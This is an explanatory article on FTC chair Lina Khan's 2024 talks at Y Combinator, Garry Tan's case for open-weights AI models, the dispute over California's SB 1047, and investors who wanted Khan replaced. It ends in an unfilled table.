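# Lina Khan's 2024 Y Combinator appearances and Garry Tan's support for the FTC

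## How the FTC and Y Combinator came together, to February 2024

In 2024 Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), spoke at two events of Y Combinator, the best-known investor in very young technology companies. The FTC, a US agency, enforces consumer protection law and antitrust, the law against monopolising a market and against mergers that may substantially lessen competition. Under Khan it was in court against Amazon and Meta, and in the second half of the year some prominent technology investors and donors wanted her replaced. Garry Tan, Y Combinator's chief executive, supported her. He shared her view that a few companies had too much power over what startups could build and sell, and both came to favour AI models that anyone can download.

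### The agency and the accelerator

Khan became known for "Amazon's Antitrust Paradox", a 2017 article in the Yale Law Journal, and joined the FTC in 2021 as its youngest-ever appointee, according to the podcast Capitalisn't, in *Lina Khan's Vision of Capitalism*. For about forty years, American courts had judged companies chiefly by their effect on consumers, which in practice often meant prices. Khan argued that a company could charge low prices and still gain dangerous power over its rivals and suppliers. The podcast's hosts at Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, call her a "new Brandeisian", after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court justice who distrusted very large companies because of their size. A rival preferred the term "hipster antitrust". *Lina Khan's Anti-Monopoly Power* (Covert, 2023) gives an admiring account in which the FTC gave up on its mission in the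 1970s and Khan upended the agency.

An FTC chair has less power than admirers or enemies tend to imply. The agency has five seats, and the chair needs a majority vote to sue or to adopt a rule. On its own authority, the FTC can investigate, compel companies to hand over documents, publish guidelines and adopt some rules. It can also try a company before its own administrative judge, though the company can appeal to the commissioners and then to a federal court. The agency has to persuade a federal judge to freeze a merger during such a case or to collect most kinds of fine. Khan's FTC failed in court to stop Microsoft from buying the game maker Activision Blizzard and Meta from buying the virtual-reality developer Within, as the Washington Examiner noted in *Vance says FTC's Lina Khan doing 'pretty good job'*.

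The Justice Department has its own antitrust lawyers, who enforce the same merger law as the FTC, and it alone can bring criminal charges. The two agencies agree on which will take each investigation, mostly based on which knows the industry better. So in early 2024 the Justice Department was suing Google while the FTC was suing Amazon, and Khan had no say over the Google case.

Y Combinator is an accelerator that takes in startups in batches, gives them money and twelve weeks of coaching, and then presents them to investors at a "Demo Day". When it began in 2005, it paid $6,000 per founder for about 7% of each startup, according to Fast Company's *How Y Combinator, champion of 'little tech,' became the biggest machine*. From 2022 the standard deal was $500,000, of which $125,000 bought a 7% stake and the rest turned into shares later, on the best terms the startup gave other early investors.

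Shares in a private startup usually pay nothing until an exit, meaning a sale of the company or a stock market listing, and most startups never reach a good one. According to Fast Company, Y Combinator said 5.5% of its companies had become "unicorns", private companies worth over $1 billion, and its graduates were together worth more than $600 billion. A few very large successes therefore make up for the rest. When Heyzap, a mobile gaming startup from the 2009 batch, sold for $45 million, a 7% stake would have been worth about $3 million. The same stake in a company that lists at $50 billion would be worth $3.5 billion, though later investors dilute the stake in both cases. An investor with that kind of portfolio has a real interest in whether a startup can grow to displace Google, as well as in whether Google may buy it.

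Tan was the tenth employee of the data company Palantir. He went through Y Combinator in 2008 with the blogging service Posterous, which Twitter later bought, and in 2012 he co-founded a venture firm, Initialized Capital. His $300,000 investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was worth $2.4 billion when Coinbase listed in 2021. He took over Y Combinator in January 2023 and still ran it in September 2026, when Gazetteer SF's *Into the Garryverse* (2026) appeared. He described himself as a centre-left Democrat but spent much of his energy fighting the left wing of San Francisco's city government, so he was not an obvious ally for Khan, whom progressives admired.

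### Gatekeepers and model weights

Startups usually have to go through a larger company to reach their customers. If a startup makes a phone app, Apple or Google has to approve it and may take up to 30% of what users spend in it. If it sells goods online, it probably needs Amazon, and if it publishes restaurant reviews, many of its readers will come from Google searches. These larger companies are usually called gatekeepers because they control access to customers or to inputs that other businesses need. A startup is worse off when the gatekeeper also sells a competing product, because the gatekeeper can then put its own product first (self-preferencing) or deny interoperability, which means stopping the startup's product from working with its own. Beeper, a Y Combinator startup that gathers several messaging services into one app, had to fight Apple for interoperability because Apple's iMessage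 shuts other services out. Gatekeepers reply that they are protecting users from fraud and malware. This is sometimes true, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell a security rule from a commercial one.

AI brought a new kind of gatekeeper. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, predicts the next word by converting text into numbers and running them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The billions of numbers it multiplies by are called weights, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. Training a leading model costs many millions of dollars, but anyone with the resulting file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. The developer of a closed model, such as OpenAI with GPT-4, keeps the file and lets other companies send requests through an API, an interface between one company's software and another's service, usually for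 a fee. That developer can raise the price, change the model or cut off a startup's access, and may see what the startup's customers type. The developer of an open-weights model publishes the file, as Meta did with Llama 2 in July 2023, so a startup can modify the model and run it on machines it chooses. The training data and code may still be private, and the startup still needs chips, which most startups rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

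### A lobbyist and a conversation, October and November 2023

Y Combinator had occasionally taken political stands before Tan, for instance against the Stop Online Piracy Act, but it had no head of public policy until Tan hired Luther Lowe in October 2023. Lowe had spent more than a decade at Yelp, the review site, complaining to the authorities that Google favoured its own services in search results. The University of Utah's *Luther Lowe* describes his work to persuade the European Commission that Google was breaking competition law, and cites Vanity Fair's claim that nobody in the United States had antagonised Google more. Lowe and Tan had met through a partner at Initialized and spent time together on a trip to Congress in November 2022, according to Axios' *Y Combinator hires Yelp veteran to lead public policy* (2023). Lowe expected to work on access to talent (immigration, and a ban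 on noncompete clauses, which stop workers from joining or starting a rival business), access to markets (including antitrust), and AI, which was the business of more than half of the latest batch of startups.

Axios also identified the difficulty in the job. Startups need protection from Google, Meta and Amazon, but their investors have often made money by selling startups to those companies. Lowe said many venture capitalists did not want to antagonize companies they profited from. The National Venture Capital Association (2023) had just told the FTC and the Justice Department that their draft merger guidelines rested on a "myopic and misguided" view of innovation. In December, Fortune (2023) reported that a group of venture firms had protested that the FTC could make it harder to exit through acquisition. Lowe's answer, which he got from Tan, was that a founder who wants to sell is better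 off with five possible buyers than with one. This argument is sound in the long run, since a lone buyer can dictate the price, but it doesn't help a founder whose only bidder this year is a company that the FTC would sue.

Within a month, Khan made her first trip to the Bay Area as chair, for two days of talks and dinners. *FTC Chair Lina Khan looks for allies and leads in Silicon Valley* (Hu and Bensinger, 2023) described the trip as an attempt to shed her reputation as the scourge of Big Tech. On Thursday 2 November she spoke at Stanford, beginning with the region's semiconductor pioneers and the value of open markets for new technologies, then telling the industry that existing antitrust law covered AI (Khan, 2023, *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*). SIEPR's *FTC's Lina Khan warns Big Tech over AI* led with this warning. On Friday she appeared on stage with Tan at Y Combinator's San Francisco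 office, before an audience of founders and journalists, and said that Washington needed to hear directly from founders about the risks they saw.

Y Combinator released the audio four days later. Its accompanying post, *FTC Chair Lina Khan on AI regulation, startup acquisitions, and more* (2023), lists the subjects as how the FTC thinks about startup acquisitions, AI regulation, and a "level playing field" for later startups, with audience questions in the second half. Khan took a firm line on mergers that day, and the FTC was preparing a letter to a Republican lawmaker defending its merger policy. On AI, Hu and Bensinger reported that she told an audience of tech workers and investors in San Francisco that a handful of companies might already control the critical inputs, and that the FTC was looking at every layer, from chips to cloud services to data. Tan afterwards called their conversation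 "productive".

It was the first of three Y Combinator events at which Khan spoke in twelve months, and the only one in 2023. The second was RemedyFest, in February 2024. The third was on 25 July 2024, and her speech there was published as *Remarks by Chair Lina M. Khan* (2024).

### RemedyFest, 27 February 2024

RemedyFest was a one-day conference in Washington on what to do about the largest technology companies. Y Combinator hosted it with Bloomberg Beta, the venture fund of the financial data company Bloomberg. In antitrust, a "remedy" is what a court or agency imposes on a company that has broken the law, from a promise of better behaviour to a break-up.

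In *Remarks of Chair Lina M. Khan*, Khan (2024) began with what startups had told the FTC about gatekeepers: they charge high fees, demote or hide apps without telling the developer, copy ideas, and end thriving businesses overnight with no notice. She then made a joke that the press picked up. Ronald Reagan used to say that the most terrifying words in English were an offer of help from the government, and Khan suggested that for many developers they might now be a message from the App Store's support team that "your application has been rejected".

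Khan cited two historical precedents. In 1956 the Justice Department settled an antitrust suit against AT&T, the telephone monopoly, with a consent decree, a settlement that binds like a court order. AT&T kept its telephone network and the factories that equipped it, but had to license its existing patents for free. These included patents from Bell Labs, its research arm, where the transistor was invented. Small companies could now build on that work without AT&T's permission, and Khan cited empirical research that a wave of innovation followed, led by young and small companies.

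Economists led by Martin Watzinger traced later patents that drew on Bell's and found the wave of innovation in other industries but not in telecommunications, where AT&T still controlled who could sell equipment. Free technology helped newcomers only where the monopolist could not also bar them from the customers, so free access to AI models may not be enough by itself. The programme note for an April 2024 panel on the AT&T and IBM cases, in Charles River Associates' *Chicago Booth 2024 Antitrust and Competition Conference* (2024), records a view among other scholars that both cases had minimal long-term effect.

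Khan's other precedent was the government's 1998 suit against Microsoft. Web browsers threatened Windows because a service that runs in a browser will run on any operating system, which gives the operating system's owner less control over what people use. Khan said that Microsoft schemed to kill browsers off for that reason, and that the lawsuit stopped it from gaining more control and cleared a path for small firms like Google. This is plausible but hard to prove, since nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done to Google without the suit. An appeals court threw out the order to split Microsoft in two, and the case ended in a settlement with rules of conduct. If Khan is right, even a suit that doesn't break up a company can open a market. By the time of her speech, the Justice Department was suing Google as well.

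Khan then turned to AI with a more recent case. The FTC had sued in 2021 to stop Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, from buying Arm, whose designs Nvidia's rivals depend on. Nvidia abandoned the deal before any court ruled. Khan pointed out that both companies had flourished since. Their share prices did rise sharply, but that is weak evidence about competition, since a merged company's shares might have risen sharply too.

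There was, she repeated, no AI exemption from the laws on the books. A company that wants to train AI on its customers' data has to tell them so openly, for example, and may not slip the change into its terms of service after the fact. Three principles guided the FTC's work:

- **Bottlenecks.** The agency would watch the inputs to AI, such as cloud computing and the chips called GPUs, for signs that powerful firms were using control of them to extract fees or dictate terms. It had opened an inquiry in January into the big cloud companies' investments in AI developers, and Khan wanted to know whether Microsoft, Google and Amazon demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return, as Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024) reported.
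- **Business incentives.** Advertising had given companies a reason to collect data without end, and model training could give them another. Startups had told Khan of their fear that by using a big company's model they were feeding it their commercial secrets.
- **Workable remedies.** Khan wanted bright-line rules that are easy to administer. Some data, such as health records and location, would be off limits for training, and a company that broke competition law would not keep the scale and data it had gained by doing so.

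Khan went beyond her prepared speech when an audience member asked how to deal with large companies' stakes in AI firms. Axios (2024) reported her answer that lawmakers have tools beyond antitrust and should consider "structural separations", which forbid a company to own two lines of business at once. The prepared speech did not mention open-weights models.

She ended by rejecting what she called a common misconception, that tech companies are a "monolith" with a single set of interests. This was especially useful to Y Combinator because it undercut the idea that Google and Amazon could speak for startups in Washington. The venture firms' letter two months earlier suggests that little tech didn't have a single set of interests either. Y Combinator was also an odd underdog. When Tan described it as the antidote to big corporate interests, Fast Company remarked that he sounded rather like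 the Big Tech executives who praise the small businesses on their platforms.

Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, gave the keynote and was much blunter than Khan. She wanted to break up the giants, block vertical integration (a company's purchase of its own suppliers or distributors), stop approving mergers based on promises, and require interoperability. She also proposed barring Google, Microsoft and Amazon, as the major cloud companies, from operating large language models (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, *In Keynote Speech, Warren Urges Stronger Antitrust Enforcement*, 2024). Khan had pointed lawmakers to similar separations in her answer about AI investments, but in general terms and without naming a company. Warren also counted it as a success that transactions above $5 billion had fallen by 60% between 2021 and 2023. Higher interest rates contributed to that decline,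 and investors waiting for an exit would not welcome it.

The surprising speaker was JD Vance, the Ohio Republican who became Donald Trump's running mate that July. He had been a venture capitalist and had worked for the investor Peter Thiel, but he brought the same message as Warren and Khan, as The Verge's *J.D. Vance is anti-Big Tech, pro-crypto* observed. According to The Hill's *Vance* (2024), he told the audience that many Republican colleagues thought Khan was engaged in something fundamentally evil, but he saw her as one of the few people in the Biden administration "doing a pretty good job". He added that this set him apart from most of his party, according to Legal Dive. He liked that her understanding of competition was broader and not "so obsessed on pricing power".

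Vance worried, however, that some of his allies on competition were "a little too pro-censorship". Four days earlier, after Google's image generator got the race of historical figures wrong, he had called for Google to be broken up, arguing that a progressive company had monopolistic control of information. Warren also wanted to break up Google, but her aim was to let other companies compete with it.

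## The case for open AI models that Tan and Khan made, May to July 2024

Khan did not mention open-weights models in her prepared speech at RemedyFest, but they were her main subject at Y Combinator five months later. Between the two speeches, Tan made much the same case for them, first in an interview in Washington on 22 May, transcribed in The Economic Club of Washington, D.C.'s *Executive Conversation* (2024), and then in a post on Y Combinator's website on 3 June.

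### Tan's argument

When the interviewer asked where AI would be in five years, Tan said he had "nightmares" about a few "hyper-dominant models" taking the whole market. Their owners could then charge more to businesses that had nowhere else to go, which he called rent extraction. He saw language models as a platform that other companies build on, and he judged platforms by how much room they leave for those companies. He considered SpaceX a good platform because Astranis, a Y Combinator satellite startup, built its business on SpaceX's launches even though it might compete with SpaceX's Starlink. He also praised Amazon's cloud service. His bad example was Apple's Siri, which he thought was still stupid two years into the boom in language models because it was a closed platform.

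"Open" has more than one meaning. SpaceX and Amazon keep their designs private and are open only in the sense that they sell to anyone, including rivals. A closed model with a public API is open in the same way. Tan mentioned Casetext, a Y Combinator company that was among the first to get access to GPT-4 and then sold itself to Thomson Reuters for what he said was $600 million. A startup can evidently do very well using a closed model. The case for open weights therefore has to depend on what a closed model's owner might do later, which was much of Khan's argument in July.

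In his June post *Why YC went to DC*, Tan (2024) reported telling White House officials and leaders of both parties to put open models first, because closed ones "can limit competition and concentrate power". He also wanted the government to compel interoperability and curb self-preferencing, as the American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have done. A Senate committee approved that bill in January 2022 and it died without a floor vote, though Tan wrote that lobbyists killed it in 2021. Tan asked for more steps like the FTC's ban on noncompete clauses. The ban would have left existing clauses for senior executives in force, but he praised it for having no exceptions.

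Tan did not oppose all regulation of AI. In May he called regulation "likely necessary" and accepted that there were probably risks of bioterrorism and cyberattacks. He supported the work of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, and large parts of President Biden's executive order on AI, which he liked for not being prescriptive. He was alarmed by "some of the bills that we're seeing out of California", and by the chance that laws against a "sci-fi concern" would leave the market to a few companies. In the June post he wrote that fears of bad actors using open models had "so far proven to be overblown". This is compatible with what he said in May, but it covers only the models available at the time, and the worry about bioterrorism was mostly about stronger future models.

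### What Y Combinator stood to gain

Tan told the Economic Club that he would rather have 10,000 companies worth a billion dollars each than ten worth a trillion each. Both add up to $10 trillion, so the preference concerns only how that value is divided among companies. His reasons were prosperity and consumer choice. The preference also suits an investor that buys into very new companies, but this is an inference, and Tan did not give it as a reason.

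Y Combinator's interest in cheap models is also an inference, but a fairly safe one. Tan expected to fund more than 500 companies in 2024, almost all related to AI in some way. If a startup spent its $500,000 from Y Combinator only on models, the money would last 25 months at $20,000 a month, or about eight months at $60,000. But Y Combinator also had ties to the leading closed developers. Tan described OpenAI as a Y Combinator spin-out, and said that Y Combinator alumni had started Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models.

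### Tan on the FTC and on Khan

In these months, Tan praised the FTC's actions rather than Khan herself. His post names the agency and its noncompete ban but doesn't mention her. At the Economic Club, he recalled RemedyFest and named Warren and Vance as highlights, although Khan had also spoken there. After he and Khan talked in 2023, he used the word "productive" to describe the conversation, not her.

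Newcomer's *Crypto, Antitrust and 'American Dynamism' on the Ballot*, from October 2024, says that Tan supported Khan's approach because it was good for little tech, but the newsletter doesn't quote him. That month he co-hosted "Little Tech for Harris", a fundraiser for Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president. According to The Hill's *Harris backers praise Lina Khan at tech-focused fundraiser*, some executives there applauded Khan, but it names only Jeremy Stoppelman, the chief executive of Yelp and another of the hosts. Tan clearly supported the noncompete ban and tougher antitrust policy, but there is little evidence that he admired Khan personally. The warmest praise on record is Khan's for Tan, whom she called "a fierce advocate for little tech companies" at the start of her July speech.

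### Khan's speech of 25 July

Khan spoke at Y Combinator's San Francisco office. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division, was also there, according to Government Technology's *Will California's Proposed AI Models Act Stifle Innovation?*, reprinted from the San Francisco Chronicle. Two days earlier, Meta had released Llama 3.1, an open model whose largest version came close to the best closed models. A Fortune headline had called it a possible game changer with "a lot of unknowns".

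Khan began with open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and reuse. Her example was Linux, an operating system that runs the New York Stock Exchange and the particle accelerators at CERN. She said some of Y Combinator's most successful companies might never have existed without open-source software.

The term "open source" does not translate neatly to AI, however, so the FTC uses "open-weights models". A programmer can change what Linux does by rewriting the responsible lines of code, but weights have no such lines, so a startup that wants a model to behave differently usually has to fine-tune it by training it further on its own examples. Tan's post had defined open-source models by their public code, which doesn't fit Llama well, because Meta kept its training data private. The FTC's staff had used the narrower term in a post of 10 July, which the agency removed in 2025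 (Bellan, 2025, *FTC removes Lina Khan-era posts about AI risks and open source*). The staff also mentioned a benefit that Khan left out of her speech, which is that some open-weights models run on a consumer's own device and so improve privacy (Jung, *TechFreedom Delivers Remarks at FTC's August Open Commission Meeting*).

Khan's argument started from the cost of building large models. Smaller companies struggle to build them because the biggest technology companies have the most engineers, computing power and data. If someone publishes the weights of a good model, founders can skip the training and spend their money on the product, and venture capitalists can fund new uses instead of paying for the same groundwork again.

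She then said that open weights could free startups from "the arbitrary whims of closed developers and cloud gatekeepers", since startups would be less likely to have "the ground shift under them" when a model's owner raised the price of its API.

In a hypothetical example, a startup earns $100,000 a month, pays $20,000 to the developer of a closed model and has $60,000 of other costs. The developer then triples its price. A second startup has the same revenue and other costs but uses an open-weights model, paying $20,000 a month to a hosting company and $10,000 for an engineer's time to keep the model running. When the host triples its price, the startup copies the weights to another host that charges $25,000 a month, and spends a one-time $30,000 on moving and testing.

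| Dollars per month | Closed, before | Closed, after | Open weights, before | Open weights, after moving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Model or hosting | 20,000 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 25,000 |
| Engineering | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Other costs | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Profit | 20,000 | −20,000 | 10,000 | 5,000 |

In the year after the price rise, the first startup loses $240,000, while the second makes $30,000 after paying for the move. Without a rise, the first makes $240,000 a year and the second makes $120,000, so the open-weights model is in effect insurance with a premium of $120,000 a year. If the price either triples at the start of the year or stays the same, and the chance of a rise is the same for both startups, the insurance is worth buying when that chance is above about 31%.

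The example overstates the advantage of open weights in one respect, because the first startup might switch to another closed developer. It would have to rewrite and retest its product, but the loss would be much smaller. Prices were also falling in 2024. OpenAI charged $30 for GPT-4 to read a million tokens (fragments of words) in March 2023, and $5 for its successor GPT-4o in May 2024. The danger Khan described applies to a market with fewer developers, the kind Tan feared. But free models probably help to keep closed ones cheap, which benefits even startups that never use a free model.

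Open weights do less about the "cloud gatekeepers". The second startup could leave its host, but probably for another of the big cloud companies. Khan also claimed that open weights could promote competition "across the AI stack", meaning at every layer from chips to finished products. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, was more doubtful in *Competition, Innovation, Research*, part of a report it published five days after the speech. It judged that open weights were unlikely to change much among the developers of the most advanced models, because few could get the computing power. Meta expected to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of the year, while leading universities had hundreds. The agency's judgment seems right, because a startup that downloads Llama can compete with other companies that sell legal software or customer service, but is no nearer to competing with Meta or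 Nvidia. The agency still came out in favour of open models, while calling for active monitoring of the risks (NTIA, 2024).

### Three cautions

Khan's first caution was about who owns the model. She said some companies are "open-first, closed-later": they use openness to attract developers, grow quickly, lock in their users and then close. Her example was one of the FTC's lawsuits against Meta. Facebook had let outside developers build apps that worked with it, and later restricted access for those that challenged it.

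Meta was then a leading supplier of open weights, so Khan's speech recommended a kind of product and discussed the FTC's suit against one of its main makers. The two positions are consistent, since a company's reasons for being open today may not last. But the precedent is weaker than she made it sound. In January 2022 the judge in the Meta case refused to let the FTC pursue the claims about app developers, because Facebook had dropped the policy in 2018. The situations also differ, because Facebook could cut off an app overnight, whereas Meta cannot delete Llama from a startup's servers. Meta can still stop publishing new versions, and an old model falls behind within a year or so. Some at Y Combinator also worried about depending on Meta. Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail and a partner there, wanted a "whole coalition" for open source so as not to "bet everything on Facebook saving us",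 according to a transcript of Y Combinator's *Gmail Creator Paul Buchheit on AGI, Open Source Models, Freedom*.

Khan's second caution was that licences can stop developers from using a published model to compete. She named no company, but Llama's licence is a good example. It required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission, and until Llama 3.1 it banned using Llama's output to improve a rival language model. The user threshold hardly matters to a startup, but the ban on using output could matter a lot.

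The third was misuse, as people were already using AI to clone voices for fraud and to make sexual images of others, including children, without their consent. "This isn't speculation," Khan said. Closed models do not prevent such misuse. In January 2024, someone used ElevenLabs, a closed service, to fake Biden's voice in calls to New Hampshire voters. But ElevenLabs could suspend the user's account, which the publisher of an open-weights model cannot do, and users can also train away an open model's refusals. Khan treated such misuse as an existing drawback of open models, which she still favoured. Tan had not addressed it in his "overblown" remark.

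### Talent, inputs and data

Besides open weights, Khan listed the FTC's ban on noncompete clauses among the ways to help startups. She said it would let 30 million Americans move freely between employers. Her audience had less to gain than she implied, because California has refused to enforce most noncompetes since 1872. The ban would have helped San Francisco founders mainly when they hired from other states, and a Texas court set it aside before it took effect.

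On inputs, Khan returned to the Nvidia case and the cloud inquiry. She said her rule against quietly changing terms of service served competition as well as privacy, because a large company has far more users to take data from than a startup does. The FTC's new Office of Technology, which led this work, employed alumni of Y Combinator startups.

### Scott Wiener and SB 1047

The sharpest disagreement at the event was over SB 1047, a state bill covering AI models that took more than $100 million and 10^26 arithmetic operations to train. It would have required developers to test these models for the ability to cause catastrophic harm, take precautions, and be able to shut down any model still in their possession. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, was the Democratic state senator for the district that includes Y Combinator's office. In a June letter signed by more than 140 founders, Y Combinator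 opposed the bill and said it "could gravely harm California's ability to retain its AI talent", according to Geek News Central's *'Little Tech' Brings A Big Flex To Sacramento* (2024).

In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) answered both the letter and similar statements from Andreessen Horowitz, a large venture firm. He had the stronger argument on several points. Y Combinator had written that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", because they would have to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. Wiener replied that perjury means knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about a model would not qualify. He nevertheless dropped the perjury provision in August. Companies could not avoid the bill by leaving California, since it covered any developer that did business there.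 Its $100 million threshold also made it very unlikely to apply to the "pedestrian software" that Y Combinator was worried about. Wiener added that Y Combinator was among the first groups he had approached, in 2023, and that he was still waiting for its detailed proposals.

A better objection was that the bill could hurt startups indirectly. It exempted them in practice, but it might not exempt the companies that gave them their models. If Meta could be liable for what a stranger did with Llama, it might stop publishing the weights. The largest version of Llama 3.1 took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train, which was below the threshold, but a successor with three times the computing power would have crossed it. Wiener answered that the duty to shut a model down ended once the model left the developer's hands, and that amendments limited liability for models that others had changed significantly.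 He also pointed out that anyone harmed by a model could already sue its developer under ordinary law. So the bill would have added some risk for Meta, though probably not much, and nobody outside the company could tell how much would make it stop publishing the weights. Meta had just said it would withhold future models from the European Union because of the rules there, though Wiener called his bill "so much more narrow".

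He defended SB 1047 on stage on 25 July with Tan in the front row, but the two did not debate. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the research team Google Brain and a surprise speaker, compared the bill to making the manufacturers of electric motors ensure that nobody used their products illegally. "I would stop making electric motors," he said, according to Government Technology. SB 1047 required tests and reasonable precautions against mass casualties and damage of at least $500 million, so the comparison would better fit a law that punished developers for any misuse. The harms on Khan's list, cloned voices and sexual images, would mostly have fallen outside the bill.

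Wiener said he was open to amendments, including some that Anthropic had proposed that week. Tan said afterwards that he still disagreed, because the bill would make it harder for founders to build new AI tools. Khan declined to comment directly on the bill and said only that openness in AI was important, in part because building a model from scratch costs billions. Her support for open weights was still useful to the bill's opponents, who claimed to be defending open weights too. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September. *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues, 2024) discusses his decision. Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, where he blamed such bills on "science fiction narratives" about superintelligence, much as Tan had in May.

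## The investors who wanted Khan replaced, July to November 2024

In the week of Khan's San Francisco speech, two major Democratic donors said on television that Kamala Harris should replace her. Harris had been the presumptive nominee for only a few days. Khan's term was due to end in September, but she could stay until the Senate confirmed a successor, so her future at the FTC depended mostly on who won the election. According to Quartz, a group of donors had already urged President Biden in September 2023 to fire her if he won a second term.

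### The critics and their interests

Reid Hoffman co-founded LinkedIn, sat on Microsoft's board and was a partner at the venture firm Greylock. He had given $7 million to the main outside group spending to elect Biden and then Harris. In *LinkedIn billionaire is going all-in on Kamala Harris*, Egan reports that Hoffman told CNN Khan was "not helping America" and that he hoped Harris would replace her. Hoffman said that antitrust was fine but "waging war is not", and that Khan was working outside the scope of her job.

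Khan's FTC had tried to stop Microsoft from buying Activision Blizzard, and in June it began investigating Microsoft's deal with Inflection AI, a startup that Hoffman had co-founded. Microsoft had hired the other founders and most of the 70 employees in March. It paid Inflection $620 million for a licence to its AI models and $30 million for a promise not to sue over the poaching, according to Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein (2026). Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, including Greylock. Hoffman had ties to both sides of the deal, which the companies had not reported as a merger.

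In early August he partly retreated, writing on X that he had never spoken to Harris about Khan and would not presume to demand Khan's dismissal, as Dayen reported in The American Prospect. He praised Khan's work on junk fees and noncompete clauses but still held that her "efforts to dismantle companies" weakened the innovation economy, made it harder to create new companies and limited how well large American ones could compete abroad. A source close to him told Quiroz-Gutierrez (*First Trump, now Harris*, 2024) that his support for Harris "doesn't hinge on anything".

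Barry Diller, the chairman of the online media company IAC, spoke to CNBC a day after Hoffman's interview. He called Khan "a dope" and said he would lobby Harris to drop her, according to Drop Site News' *Kamala Faces Her First Political Test*. Four days later, CNN reported that the FTC had several open investigations into IAC's businesses. Quartz reported that Diller then said he had misspoken, and that Khan was smart but overreached "in disrupting sensible business combinations". He had complained about Google's monopoly himself, so he was not against antitrust in general.

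Vinod Khosla attacked Khan in June, at the Collision conference in Toronto, though his attack is often listed with these two. An interviewer asked about Khan's view that it was not her job to be the "nation's champion". Khosla answered that she was "not a rational human being", didn't understand business and shouldn't be in the role, according to Web Summit's *FTC chair Lina Khan 'is not a rational human being'*. He called antitrust good for any country to have, but bad economic policy when "over-enforced". He also said that the United States was in a "techno economic war" with China and had to do everything to win it. His firm was an early investor in OpenAI, and the FTC and the Justice Department had just agreed on how to divide investigations of OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Khosla also disagreed with Khan about open models. In March he had asked on X whether anyone would have open-sourced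 the Manhattan Project.

The investor Mark Cuban made the AI argument most directly. At a Semafor event in October, he said that he would not keep Khan, because she was "hurting more than she's helping" by going after AI companies. He added on social media that AI was "a zero sum race for global dominance", according to Quartz. Sludge (2024) noted that he had objected to the government's case against Google on similar grounds since 2020. Two days after the event, he clarified that he supported most of what Khan had done and feared only the effect of break-ups on AI, according to Raw Story's *Mark Cuban, a top Harris surrogate, clarifies position on antitrust official*. If anything, Cuban's main business interest gave him reason to favour Khan, since he owned an online pharmacy that competed with drug middlemen, and the FTC had sued the three largest in September.

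Cuban's worry about AI has some merit, since the leading models cost more to train than most companies can afford. But two of the strongest American developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, were startups, and big companies had paid for much of their growth. *No Exit* (Broughman, Wansley and Weinstein, 2025) reports that Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon had put $8 billion and Google $3 billion into Anthropic. If those companies had bought them outright, the country would have had fewer leading developers. Cuban was also partly blaming the wrong official, because the Google case was the Justice Department's. The FTC did want Meta to sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which would have left Meta's AI researchers in place but reduced the advertising income that paid for them.

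An FTC spokesperson replied to Cuban that Khan believed choosing competition over "centralized corporate control" was the way to let the best ideas win, according to Common Dreams. Khan had explained her choice of targets at a TechCrunch event in Washington in June. She said the type of case mattered more than the number, and that going after the "mob boss" worked better than going after the henchmen, Fortune (2024) reported. Investors with a stake in one of the dominant companies she targeted would naturally see this approach as an attack.

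The public attacks probably made Khan harder to remove. Senator Bernie Sanders called Hoffman arrogant, unions defended Khan, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez promised "an out and out brawl" if anyone went near her. People who spoke to Fortune (2024) in September said Wall Street donors were likely to keep lobbying in private but unlikely to withhold money over her. Harris lost the election without saying publicly whether she would keep Khan.

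### Fewer acquisitions, fewer exits

The critics' best argument was about acquisitions more than Khan's manner. A venture fund raises money from pension funds, universities and other investors, and has to pay them back, usually within about ten years. It can do that only when its startups reach an exit, such as an acquisition or a public offering. If large companies stop buying startups, the money comes back late or not at all, and those investors have less to put into the next fund. Even a delay lowers the annual return. A fund that sells a stake for three times its cost after five years earns about 25% a year, compared with about 12% if the sale takes ten years.

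Most startups cannot easily list on the stock market instead. The average company that went public in the 1980s was 7.5 years old, compared with 10.7 in a more recent decade, according to the National Venture Capital Association's *Don't Hurt Startups When Reining in Big Tech*. Companies with less than $50 million in annual sales made up about half of listings before 2000 and about a quarter afterwards. A small startup therefore usually has to find a buyer. CCIA's *Recent antitrust enforcement activity caused a decline in startup acquisitions* (2025) blames the FTC and the Justice Department for a sharp fall in large companies' purchases of startups, which it says led to more shutdowns and lower returns. CCIA is a trade group for large technology companies, but J.P. Morgan's head of research also concluded that enforcement had "effectively sidelined" the largest technology buyers, according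 to Reason (2025).

Bradley Tusk's remarks that July were awkward for Khan, who had quoted him at RemedyFest as an investor worried about incumbents. "Under Trump, there was a ton of liquidity," he told Mathews (2024) in *Silicon Valley is at war with itself over Kamala Harris vs. Trump*. "Under Biden, there was not." He said Trump didn't necessarily deserve the credit or Biden the blame, and he planned to give money to Harris. But he thought people would vote based on what they had lived through.

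At the TechCrunch event, Khan's own answer was partly Lowe and Tan's point about having more possible buyers. She also said that about 98% of reported deals went ahead without a closer look. That figure can be checked because companies have to report most large mergers to both agencies and then wait, usually for 30 days. If a deal looks worrying, one agency opens an initial investigation and can then issue a "second request", a demand for documents that usually delays the deal by months.

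| Year to 30 September | Mergers reported | Initially investigated | Second requests | Enforcement actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
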